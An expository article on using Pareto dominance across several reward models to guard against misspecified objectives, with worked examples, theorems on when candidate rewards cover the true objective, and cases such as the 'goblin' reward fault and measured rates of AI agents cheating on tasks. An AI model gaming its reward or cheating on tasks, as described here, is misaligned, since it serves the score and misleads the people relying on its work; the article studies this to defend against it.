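# Pareto dominance across several reward models as a protection against misspecified objectives

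## Misspecified rewards and the idea of a Pareto filter

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores are a stand-in for what the developers want, and a system that becomes very good at earning them can end up doing something nobody wanted. One proposed protection, a Pareto filter, scores every available plan under several scoring rules and discards a plan if another does at least as well under every rule and better under at least one. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who compared states of society in the same way. A change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off counts as an improvement, however one weighs people against each other.

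A plan can be any option that a developer or a system might choose, such as a sequence of actions, a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) or a single chatbot response.

### Reward functions and how they go wrong

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences, from the proxy that the system maximises instead. The system uses a proxy because the true function is too complex to write down exactly. The true objective is what the designers want, and no available score measures it exactly.

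People write some proxies by hand, and the numbers can be hard to defend. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, ask whether a self-driving car should lose 10, 100 or 1,000,000 points for hitting a piece of street furniture, and observe that the designer picks the scale without much justification. Other proxies are programs, such as the unit tests that check whether a piece of code works. For qualities that no program can check, developers train a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict human judgements. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard method, in which people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses that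 score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model, and the reward model then inherits that model's blind spots.

A reward function is misspecified, on the definition that Wang and colleagues use, when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the options. Order is what counts. A reward function that gives every plan ten points too many still leads to the right choice, whereas one that puts a bad plan above a good one may not. For policies there is a precise version, which Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, take from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. Write $J(p)$ for the average reward that policy $p$ earns under the proxy and $J^*(p)$ for the average it earns under the true reward. The two reward functions form a hackable pair if two available policies $p$ and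 $q$ exist with

$$J(p) < J(q) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(p) > J^*(q).$$

A proxy that meets this condition can be harmless if nobody searches hard enough to reach $q$. Reward hacking occurs when the search reaches $q$ and the system gains reward in ways that do not serve the true objective.

Searching for high scores makes bad outputs more likely than the proxy's apparent accuracy on ordinary cases would suggest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a blend, $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is the output's true acceptability and $s$ is something spurious. Selecting for high $r$ selects for both $q$ and $s$, and the outputs with the most $s$ may have little $q$. The paper also gives a small example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

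OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case of a misspecified reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and the habit got worse in later models. The company traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. One reward signal in training was meant to encourage that personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, this signal tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without them. The models learned to use the words more often, even for users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality, because reinforcement learning does not confine a habit to the setting that rewarded it. Reusing the models' own outputs as training data can spread the habit further. OpenAI retired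 the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described this pattern in 2016, in a game-playing agent that pursued reward signals at the expense of other measures of success. AI agents still do this, though the best models now do it rarely. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and double-digit percentages for several other companies' models. Gray Swan commented that agents have such opportunities many times a day, so even a small rate adds up.

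### Dominance and the Pareto front

The goblins came from a fault in one reward signal among many, and that is the kind of fault a Pareto filter is meant for. Suppose a developer has several candidate reward functions, any of which might represent the true objective, and does not know which to trust. Together they make up an ensemble. Write $J_i(p)$ for the score of plan $p$ under candidate $i$. Plan $q$ dominates plan $p$ when

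$$J_i(q) \ge J_i(p) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad J_i(q) > J_i(p) \text{ for at least one } i.$$

The Pareto front is the set of plans that no available plan dominates:

$$F = \{\, p : \text{no available } q \text{ dominates } p \,\}.$$

The Pareto filter is the rule that only plans in $F$ may be chosen.

An example with five plans and three reward models shows how this works. The developer can see each plan's three scores but not the last column.

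| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Modest | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Default (do nothing new) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tuned-1 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tuned-2 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Models 1 and 2 are badly misspecified. Model 1 ranks Tuned-1 highest and model 2 ranks Tuned-2 highest, although these are the two worst plans on the list. Model 3 never ranks a worse plan above a better one, and it ranks the best plan highest. A developer who knew this would use only model 3, but the scores alone don't show it.

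Sound scores higher than Modest and Default under all three models, so it dominates both and the filter discards them. To dominate one of the remaining three plans, another plan would have to score at least as high under every model. None does, because each of the three has the sole top score under one model (Tuned-1 with 20 under model 1, Tuned-2 with 10 under model 2, Sound with 7 under model 3). The front is therefore Sound, Tuned-1 and Tuned-2.

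The definition lets one plan dominate another even if some models score them equally, as when Modest dominates Default although model 3 gives both a 5. A stricter version would require the dominant plan to score higher under every candidate. Where scores are coarse, as with pass-or-fail checks, that would leave many pairs of plans unranked. *GPDPO* (2026), a training method that learns from pairs of responses in which one dominates the other, compared the two versions on a small language model with two rewards. The strict version discarded the tied pairs and lowered accuracy by 1.51 percentage points, to 63.48%. Ranking the responses by a single merged score lowered it further, to 61.81%. This is limited evidence, from one small model, that dominance can carry useful information that is lost when scores are merged. The experiment tested dominance as a source of training signal, so it gives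 little evidence about whether dominance protects against a wrong reward.

### Why supporters expect it to help

The argument for using several objectives is older than the reward models it is now applied to. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) reviewed the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI and found that all of them require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They argued that maximising the expected value of a single number is poorly suited to such decisions. They proposed keeping the values separate, as a vector, and choosing actions by some rule other than a weighted sum.

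In the forum review *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that each objective can serve as a "safety objective" against all the others. An agent that pursued only human happiness might keep people happy but confined. A second objective, human autonomy, would count heavily against that plan. Similarly, an agent that pursued only the fulfilment of preferences might cause suffering along the way, which the happiness objective would count against. The more varied the objectives are, the harder it should be for a plan to score well on all of them while badly harming something people care about.

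To merge three scores into one, someone has to weight them, and a poor choice of weights can undo the benefit of having three. With equal weights, Tuned-1 has the highest total in the table, 25 against 21 for Sound, but halving the weight on model 1 puts Sound first, by 17.5 to 15. The scores alone don't show which weighting is sensible. Dominance needs no weights, because it depends only on the order in which each model ranks the plans. Multiplying all of model 1's scores by a thousand would leave the front unchanged. This answers one of the worries that Smith and colleagues raise about their own programme, that one objective will swamp the rest if their scales are badly matched.

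Summing rewards can go wrong even when each one measures something worth having. Li and colleagues trained a small language model with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of fewer than 200 tokens (the word-pieces in which such models read and write). One question asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, which is 4. A model trained only for correctness gave the right answer in 205 tokens, while the model trained on the sum of the two rewards gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens. Scored as (correct, short), the long right answer earns (1, 0) and the short wrong one earns (0, 1), so their sums are equal. Neither dominates the other, so a Pareto filter would keep both. The filter removes the wrong answer only once someone finds a response that is both right and short, which scores (1, 1) and dominates both.

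Leaving the weights open also lets people postpone a decision they are likely to get wrong. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) respond to a claim by Silver and colleagues that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. They argue that a single reward raises the risk of misspecification, and that people cannot be expected to specify rewards correctly, "especially not in one go". They propose that the system first compute a set of policies that are optimal for different trade-offs between the objectives. Somebody then selects one, the system carries it out, and an overseer reviews the result and adjusts the choice or the objectives. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for systems that serve people with different values. They propose keeping a set of policies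 and letting the people affected choose among them at the time of use.

On this view, discarding a dominated plan seems to be the only step that requires no judgement. Mannion and colleagues call an option that is superior on every objective "the clear winner". Anyone who prefers Modest to Sound must want something that none of the three models measures.

A commenter under the forum review doubted that any of this is new, arguing that a system that combines its scores into one number, by any formula, is doing ordinary single-objective learning with a complicated objective. That is a fair description of weighted sums and of the curved formulas that Smith and colleagues recommend, which penalise losses more heavily than they reward gains. It does not apply to the Pareto filter, which never combines the scores into one number and so does not rank Sound against Tuned-1. Somebody still has to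 pick from the front, though, often by using weights. For example, the method in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), which aims to make AI agents safer, first removes candidate responses that fall below minimum scores, then takes the Pareto front, and then uses a weighted formula to favour some members of it.

A more serious difficulty is that the word "objective" covers two different things. Much of the multi-objective literature deals with things that people want for their own sake. A self-driving car should save time, save energy and avoid hurting anyone, so a route that is slower, burns more fuel and is more dangerous than another is plainly worse. Candidate reward functions are instead rival guesses at the true objective, and three guesses can all be wrong about the same plan in the same direction. Li and colleagues similarly say that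 classical multi-objective learning treats its objectives as legitimate quantities to trade off, but that when the standard is an unknown true reward, being Pareto optimal among the available rewards is not sufficient. The intuition that a plan beaten on every count is safe to discard comes from cases like the car, and whether it holds for candidate rewards depends on how they relate to the true one.

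### Three questions about the filter

It is easy to ask whether a Pareto filter "works" and to mean several things at once. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Does the filter keep the best plan?
2. Does it discard only plans that have a truly better replacement?
3. Is every plan it keeps acceptable?

In the example, the best plan, Sound, stays on the Pareto front. It would drop off if the developer found a plan that exploited all three models at once and scored above 7 on each. Sound is also truly better than the discarded plans it replaces, since it is worth 7, while Modest is worth 6 and Default is worth 5.

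A filter that discards a plan only when a truly better one can replace it always keeps the best plan, because no plan is better. But a filter that keeps the best plan might still discard a decent one because a worse plan dominates it. That would matter a good deal to anyone who then chose a plan other than the best from the Pareto front.

Neither guarantee applies to the plans that remain after filtering. A plan stays on the Pareto front if no other plan dominates it, and one very high score from one mistaken model is enough to keep it there. The filter keeps Tuned-1 and Tuned-2, which each have a true value of 1, and removes Default, which does nothing new and has a true value of 5.

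## Assembling the candidate rewards and finding the undominated plans

In the example, the developer starts with three reward models and each model's score for every plan. In practice, somebody has to obtain the models, decide what kind of score to compare, and search through far more than five plans. Each of these choices affects which plans end up on the front.

### Obtaining the candidates

The obvious way to get several reward models is to train them separately. They will differ a little if they learn from the same human comparisons but start from different random settings (seeds), and more if they learn from different data or start from different language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports from earlier experiments that ensembles help more when their members already differ before fine-tuning, the last stage of training, than when they diverge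 only during it.

Each extra model costs money to train and run, and according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), organisations typically train only one reward model per domain. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs. Several small scoring layers can share one large network, or each reward model can be a small set of adjustments to a shared network. In one comparison, the second design protected better against reward hacking. Another design averages the parameters of several trained models into a single model, so it can't provide the separate scores that a Pareto filter needs.

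A developer with only one hand-written reward function can derive many candidates from it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value and the robot may drive through it. The method assumes only that designers tend to state rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind.

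A reward function here is a list of weights $w$ on features of a route, such as how much grass it crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice stated and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the robot's routes when it follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The probability that $w$ is what she really wants is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

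$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the robot sees Alice's stated reward function, $\beta$ is larger if Alice is a better designer, and $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have stated. Without $Z(w)$, a reward function that assigned high reward to all behaviour would look likely whatever she had stated. Since the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward function she could have stated. The lava weight therefore affects neither the numerator nor $Z(w)$, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

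Computing $Z(w)$ exactly means solving a planning problem for every possible stated reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps added 5% lava. Robots that combined the inferred uncertainty with cautious planning entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally, even when the designer had given them no feature for lava. The task became much harder for all methods when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

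To use this with a Pareto filter, a developer would draw a few dozen reward functions from the distribution and treat each as a candidate. The filter alone would not keep the robot out of the lava, because some of the sampled functions will make lava attractive, and a route through lava that scores best under one of them stays on the Pareto front. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by using a worst-case rule to choose the route.

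The method also depends on the starting probabilities. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, allows any space of reward functions for which Bayesian inference is feasible, but inference cannot recover a true objective that the space leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that perceives terrain as raw colour values, where probably no weighted sum of the features would represent what Alice wants.

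Designers can also write several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes one for each training environment, and the method combines them on the assumption that their errors are independent. The robot then maximises expected reward, which is equivalent to planning with the average reward function. Averaging reduces the candidates to a single score and hides their disagreements, which a Pareto filter would preserve.

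### When the sources conflict

Combining sources in this way can fail badly when they contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods that the two sources assign to each possible reward function. Every function is very unlikely according to at least one source, so every product is tiny, and rescaling the products to add up to one is likely to give a meaningless answer. Because at least one source is confidently wrong and nobody knows which, Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend falling back on a wider distribution, and much of their paper is about how wide it should be.

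Some researchers want the candidate rewards to include trade-offs in between the two sources. Suppose Alice can fly for \$1 in nine hours, \$2 in five, \$6 in two or \$9 in one, and one source suggests that she cares mostly about time and the other mostly about cost. An assistant ought to consider the middle flights and ask her. A Pareto filter keeps all four flights, because none dominates another, and it doesn't need intermediate rewards to do so. A plan that dominates another under both sources also scores at least as well under any weighted average of them, so adding such averages to the ensemble never changes the front.

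The distribution should also include reward functions that take some weights from one source and some from the other, in case each source is wrong about different things. Suppose one source scores cake 3, toast 0 and pasta 1, and the other scores them 0, 3 and 1. Taking the lower score for both cake and toast gives 0, 0 and 1, which makes pasta the best meal, although no average of the two sources would rank it first. A developer has to add this candidate deliberately, and $n$ disputed weights give $2^n$ such combinations.

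Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which works with behaviour instead of weights. It simulates a set of runs, a random share by an agent that follows the first source and the rest by an agent that follows the second. It then infers one reward function that would explain the whole set, and repeats the process to get more candidates. They prove that following any of these candidates gives at least as much true value as following the worse of the two sources. MIRD never produces the pasta reward, because neither source leads an agent to make pasta. A variant, MIRD-IF, includes it but may also produce candidates that disagree on matters where both sources agree.

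A drawback of adding candidate reward functions is that a Pareto filter may rule out fewer plans. Ties aside, each addition may enlarge the front but never shrink it, because a plan must then match or beat its rival under one more reward function to dominate it. The candidates' probabilities don't affect the result, so a reward function with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right can keep a plan on the front just as a likely one can.

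### Choosing what to compare

When a language model samples a hundred responses to one prompt, each response is a fixed text, so the filter can compare the responses' scores directly. A policy can lead to different outcomes on different runs, so the filter usually compares policies by their average scores. This is reasonable if the chosen policy will run many times, but can be misleading if it will run only once.

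*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable. Treatment A has equal chances of scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) for effectiveness and comfort, so it averages (0.5, 0.5). Treatment B always scores (0.45, 0.45). A filter that compared averages would discard B because A dominates it. But this patient wants a balance and values an outcome at the product of its two scores, so A is always worth 0, while B is worth $0.45^2 = 0.2025$.

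Their remedy is to compare whole distributions. Write $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$ for the random scores of two policies on objective $i$. The first distributionally dominates the second when

$$P(Z_1 \le v_1, \dots, Z_d \le v_d) \;\le\; P(Z'_1 \le v_1, \dots, Z'_d \le v_d) \quad \text{for all thresholds } v_1, \dots, v_d,$$

and, in addition, the first policy has strictly better odds on at least one objective taken alone. A fails this test against B. With thresholds of 1 for effectiveness and 0 for comfort, A falls at or below both half the time, and B never does because its comfort score is 0.45. So B survives. Distributional dominance implies dominance on averages but not the reverse, so this stricter test keeps the whole ordinary front and usually more.

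With two objectives, a policy that distributionally dominates another is guaranteed to have strictly higher expected utility only for people who meet two conditions. They prefer more of each objective, and improving one objective never matters more to them when the other is already high. The patient doesn't meet the second condition, because multiplying effectiveness by comfort makes comfort worth more when the treatment is more effective. The test happens to keep B here, but Röpke (2026) acknowledges in *Thinking in Trade-Offs* that the guarantee has counterexamples when the conditions aren't met.

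### Searching for the front

Finding the front of a finite list takes little computation. With $N$ plans and $k$ models there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair needs at most $k$ score comparisons. The five plans in the example make 10 pairs and at most 30 comparisons. A thousand responses under three models make 499,500 pairs and at most about 1.5 million comparisons, which take far less compute than running the reward models. A standard algorithm called PPrune, which Röpke and colleagues adapt to distributions, skips many of these comparisons. It picks any plan, scans the list, and switches whenever it finds a plan that dominates the current one. The plan it ends the scan with is on the front. It then deletes every plan that this one dominates and repeats the process on the rest. Starting from Modest, it would switch to Sound and delete Modest and Default, leaving only the two tuned plans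 to check.

Policies are usually too numerous to list. A robot with four possible actions in each of ten states has $4^{10}$ fixed policies, over a million. Researchers who study uncertain rewards have found ways to search such sets when the environment is a Markov decision process, a model of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) summarise a policy by a list $f$ of how often it takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's return under reward function $r$ is the product $r \cdot f$. Regan and Boutilier allow any reward function that satisfies a set of linear constraints, which might come from an expert's bounds, answers to questions or observed behaviour. The allowed functions form a flat-sided region, and every function in it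 is a weighted average of the corners, so the corners can serve as the ensemble.

In this literature the word "nondominated" has a different meaning. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, call a policy $g$ nondominated when some allowed reward function makes it the best of all:

$$r \cdot g > r \cdot f \quad \text{for some allowed } r \text{ and every other policy } f.$$

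The set of nondominated policies helps to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is a conservative choice. An earlier algorithm, πWitness, builds the set one policy at a time. It finds the best policy for an arbitrary reward function, then looks for another function under which a small change to a known policy would beat everything found so far. It solves for that function and repeats until no such function exists. Its searches take longer as the set grows. Oh and Kim's method uses the fact that each nondominated policy is best throughout a flat-sided region of reward functions. It works out the borders of one region, steps across each border, finds the best policy on the other side and repeats. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, and in their experiments it was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

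### Mixed plans and weighted sums

Whether such a search finds the whole Pareto front depends on whether plans may be randomised. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, assume that an agent can pick one of several policies at random at the start and follow it to the end. The average score of a mixture is then the average of its parts' scores. Under this assumption they prove, for two objectives, a result that extends to several: for every plan $p$ on the front there are weights $w_i \ge 0$, adding up to 1, such that

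$$\sum_i w_i J_i(p) = \max_q \sum_i w_i J_i(q).$$

The proof is geometric. Each plan is a point, with one axis for each model's score. Mixing two plans gives the points on the straight line between them, so the set of all plans is convex. At any point on the set's upper boundary, a flat surface can touch the set with every other point on or below it, and the tilt of that surface gives the weights. Conversely, a plan that maximises a weighted sum with all weights above zero is on the front. If a weight is zero, a dominated plan can tie for the maximum. For example, if the developer had only Modest and Default and put all the weight on model 3, both would score 5, although Modest dominates Default.

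This is closely related to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about serving several people at once, and it relies on everyone evaluating the same predictions. Critch and Russell describe two people who disagree about the colour of a cake they are about to share. Each expects 27 units of utility from a policy that gives the whole cake to whoever guesses right, compared with 20 from an even split. However, a robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights cannot carry out that policy. This problem does not arise when the reward models all score the same forecasts.

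Without mixing, the set can have dents. Suppose the developer had only models 1 and 2, and plotted model 1's scores on the horizontal axis and model 2's on the vertical axis. Tuned-2 is at (2, 10), Sound at (7, 7) and Tuned-1 at (20, 2). Nothing dominates Sound, so it is on the front. But the straight line from Tuned-2 to Tuned-1 passes above Sound, at a height of about 7.8, so for any positive weights on the two models, at least one of the tuned plans has a higher weighted sum than Sound.

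Allowing mixtures would then make the filter discard the best plan. A policy that follows Tuned-1 a third of the time and Tuned-2 otherwise scores 8 under model 1 and about 7.3 under model 2, so it dominates Sound. Yet Sound is worth 7, and the two tuned plans, the worst available, are worth 1 each. In the full example, model 3 prevents this because it gives both tuned plans a 3, so no mixture of them can reach Sound's 7. The cooking example likewise needs the candidate reward that values only pasta. Without it, an even mixture of cake and toast scores 1.5 with both sources and dominates pasta, which scores 1. Comparing whole distributions would also keep Sound, since whichever tuned plan the mixture selects gets a very low score from one of the first two models.

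So a developer who forbids randomisation but searches with πWitness, or by trying many weightings, can miss good plans. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) points out that randomisation may be ethically questionable or impossible where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment. For such cases, Röpke proposes Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation. This method repeatedly picks a target point, uses an ordinary single-objective learning algorithm to look for a policy that beats it, and rules out regions that the result shows to be dominated or unreachable. It can stop early with an approximate front, in which every member of the true front has a counterpart within a chosen tolerance on each objective.

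### Scales and margins

Separately trained reward models rarely share a scale. Models trained on comparisons between responses learn only differences in score, so even their zero points are arbitrary. Averaging requires the models to use the same unit, and a worst-case rule also requires the same zero point. In the example, the worst-case rule picks Sound, whose lowest score is 7. Subtracting 10 from all of model 1's scores doesn't change how it ranks the plans, but Sound's lowest score drops to −3 while Tuned-1's stays at 2, so the rule picks Tuned-1 instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had this problem with their cautious robots and had to choose a reference point for every reward function, such as the value of staying at the start.

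Putting reward models on a common scale takes data. Afrin and Shihab subtract each model's typical score and divide by its typical spread, both estimated from held-out examples. They warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them. A Pareto filter needs no common scale, because it uses only each model's ranking of the plans. If the filter compares average scores, however, the only safe changes to a model's scores are shifting and stretching them, because a nonlinear rescaling can reverse the order of two averages.

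Noise is harder to avoid. A policy's average score is an estimate from a limited number of runs, and one plan may seem to dominate another through luck. A cautious filter discards plan $p$ only if some plan $q$ beats it by a margin $m_i$ under every model:

$$J_i(q) > J_i(p) + m_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

With a margin of 1.5, Sound still removes Default, which it beats by 2 under each model, but no longer removes Modest, which it beats by only 1 under models 1 and 2. The margin should grow with the number of plans, because a longer list makes it more likely that some plan beats another by luck. Afrin and Shihab prove a related bound for averaged scores, showing that the amount by which the highest score among $K$ responses overstates that response's quality grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 10 responses to 10,000 doubles this bound.

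Using the margin the other way round, to ignore small losses, can leave the front empty. Under this rule, a plan dominates another if it is much better under one model and only slightly worse under the rest. For example, if three plans score (0, 0, 0), (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2), and losses of up to 1 are ignored, the second plan dominates the first, the third dominates the second, and the first dominates the third.

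## When agreement among the candidates says something about the true objective

The filter discards Modest because all three reward models score Sound at least as high. That is a good reason only if Sound is also at least as good under the true objective, which the developer can't see. When scores depend linearly on what a plan does and plans can vary freely, there is an exact condition for when the models' agreement guarantees this.

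### The weighted-sum condition

Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by a list $f$ of how often it takes each action in each state. The policy's return is linear in $f$, equal to $r_i \cdot f$ under candidate $i$ and $r^* \cdot f$ under the true reward $r^*$, so the effect of a given change to $f$ on either return doesn't depend on the starting $f$. The same holds for a language model answering a single prompt if $f$ lists the probability of each possible response and $r_i$ lists candidate $i$'s scores for those responses.

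The candidates *cover* the true objective if there are weights $a_i \ge 0$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every plan $p$,

$$J^*(p) = \sum_i a_i J_i(p) + b.$$

If the candidates cover the true objective, a plan $q$ that scores at least as high as $p$ under every candidate is truly at least as good. Subtracting one plan's equation from the other's gives

$$J^*(q) - J^*(p) = \sum_i a_i \,[\,J_i(q) - J_i(p)\,],$$

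and no term on the right is negative. This half of the argument works for any set of plans, including a short list.

The converse needs plans that can vary in every direction. From some plan, the developer must be able to make any small change to $f$ that the environment permits and still have an available plan. Policies that take every action with some positive probability have this property. Coverage is then the only way to get the guarantee, and the proof uses a result about linear inequalities called Farkas's lemma:

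1. Draw each reward function as an arrow from a common origin. The non-negative weighted sums of the candidates' arrows fill a cone.
2. If the true reward's arrow lies outside the cone, some flat surface through the origin separates the two. The cone lies on one side, perhaps touching the surface, and the true arrow lies strictly on the other.
3. Let $z$ be the arrow perpendicular to that surface, on the cone's side. Then $r_i \cdot z \ge 0$ for every candidate, but $r^* \cdot z < 0$.
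4. Take a plan with room to move and add a small multiple of $z$ to its $f$. The new plan scores at least as high under every candidate and is truly worse.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses this argument for the utilities of two groups that merge into one.

The result is closely related to Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem, in which a social planner and the members of a society all rank lotteries by expected utility. If the planner is indifferent whenever every member is, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, and several economists later supplied other proofs. Here the candidates take the members' place and the true objective takes the planner's. An important difference is that a planner can decide to respect unanimity, perhaps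 on ethical grounds, and the weighted sum follows from that decision, but nobody can decide whether the true objective matches the candidates where they all agree.

The theorem concerns plans that score at least as high under every candidate, whereas dominance also requires a higher score under at least one. This difference matters only when the candidates conflict so completely that no plan ever dominates another. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, discusses a case in which one person's utility is $x_1$, the other's is $1 - x_1$, and the decision-maker cares only about a third quantity, $x_3$. A Pareto filter with these two candidates would make no mistakes because it would not discard any plans.

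### An example with two features

Suppose that plans differ in two features, $x$ and $y$, and that the candidates are $2x + y$ and $x + 2y$. If the true objective is $x + y$, the candidates cover it, with a weight of one third on each. A change to a plan can raise either candidate while lowering the true value. For example, changing a plan by $(+1, -1.5)$ raises the first candidate by 0.5 and lowers the true value by 0.5. But it also lowers the second candidate by 2, so the changed plan doesn't dominate the original.

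Now suppose that the true objective is $3x + y$. The only weights that produce it are $5/3$ and $-1/3$, and one of these is negative, so the candidates don't cover it. The change $(-1, +2.5)$ shows the damage:

| Plan | $2x + y$ | $x + 2y$ | True value, $3x + y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, at (5, 5) | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| After, at (4, 7.5) | 15.5 | 19 | 19.5 |

The second plan gains 0.5 and 4 under the candidates but loses 0.5 under the true objective. If both plans are available, the filter discards the better one.

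When both features have positive value, these candidates cover the true objective exactly when neither feature matters more than twice as much as the other. They don't cover $3x + y$ because both give $x$ too little weight relative to $y$. Adding a candidate that gives $x$ more relative weight than $3x + y$ does, such as $4x + y$, would fix this. Switching from the first plan to the second lowers $4x + y$ by 1.5, so the second plan would no longer dominate the first.

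If the true objective lies slightly outside the covered range, the damage is limited. Nascimento proves an exact relationship for cases where plans can be mixed and form a closed, bounded set. The largest true loss from moving to a plan that scores at least as high under every candidate is twice the distance from the true objective to the nearest covered function. Distance here means the largest gap between the two functions on any plan.

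If $x$ and $y$ can each take any value from 0 to 10, the worst move in the example is from (5, 0) to (0, 10). It leaves the first candidate at 10, raises the second from 5 to 20 and lowers the true value from 15 to 10, a loss of 5. The nearest covered function is $3x + 1.5y - 2.5$, which is always within 2.5 of the true value. Many developers could accept a loss of 5, since true values in this square range from 0 to 40.

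But the bound depends on the largest error, which is hard to infer from a reward model's accuracy on typical outputs. A single plan that every model badly overrates can make the distance, and therefore the possible loss, very large.

### One candidate compared with several

With a single candidate, "$q$ dominates $p$" means that $q$ scores higher than $p$ on that candidate. The guarantee then means that the candidate and the true reward are not a hackable pair. The cone is a single ray, so the candidate covers the true objective only if the true objective is a positive multiple of the candidate plus a constant, or gives every plan the same value.

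Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that if a set of policies has room to vary in every direction, an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the two functions gives them all the same value.

Their proof is simplest when an agent may flip a coin at the start and follow one of two policies. If two reward functions never disagree, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every possible score under each function. So any other policy $p$ ties with one mixture under the first function and with one mixture under the second. If those mixtures were different, one halfway between them would rank above $p$ under one function and below it under the other, which would be a disagreement. So $p$ must tie with the same mixture under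 both functions. Since this holds for every policy, the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

Narrowing the set of policies rarely helps. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal under one of the reward functions, or only nearly deterministic policies.

Two different reward functions can rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly which differences leave the ranking unchanged. A designer can multiply all rewards by a positive number. The designer can also add reward for entering states and subtract a matching amount for leaving them, since these changes cancel over a run except for an amount fixed by the starting state. Finally, the designer can shift reward between the possible results of an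 action while keeping its expected reward the same, but this depends on how likely each result is. The paper also proves that if those probabilities change at all, reward functions that agreed before can disagree as much as its measure of distance allows. Candidates that cover the true objective in the training environment may therefore fail to cover it in another.

Adding a second candidate widens the ray to a flat wedge. In the two-feature example, the wedge contains $x + y$, for which neither candidate would be safe alone. However, adding any candidate may also make the filter discard fewer plans.

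Two candidates can cover many true objectives when there are two features, but most problems have many more features. For the robot with four possible actions in each of ten states, policies can vary in 30 independent directions. The cone from fewer than 30 candidates has no thickness in at least one direction, so a tiny change to the true reward can move it outside the cone. For a language model, the number of directions is one less than the number of possible responses. A weighted sum of three learned reward models is very unlikely to give the exact true value of every response, so developers can realistically hope only for approximate coverage.

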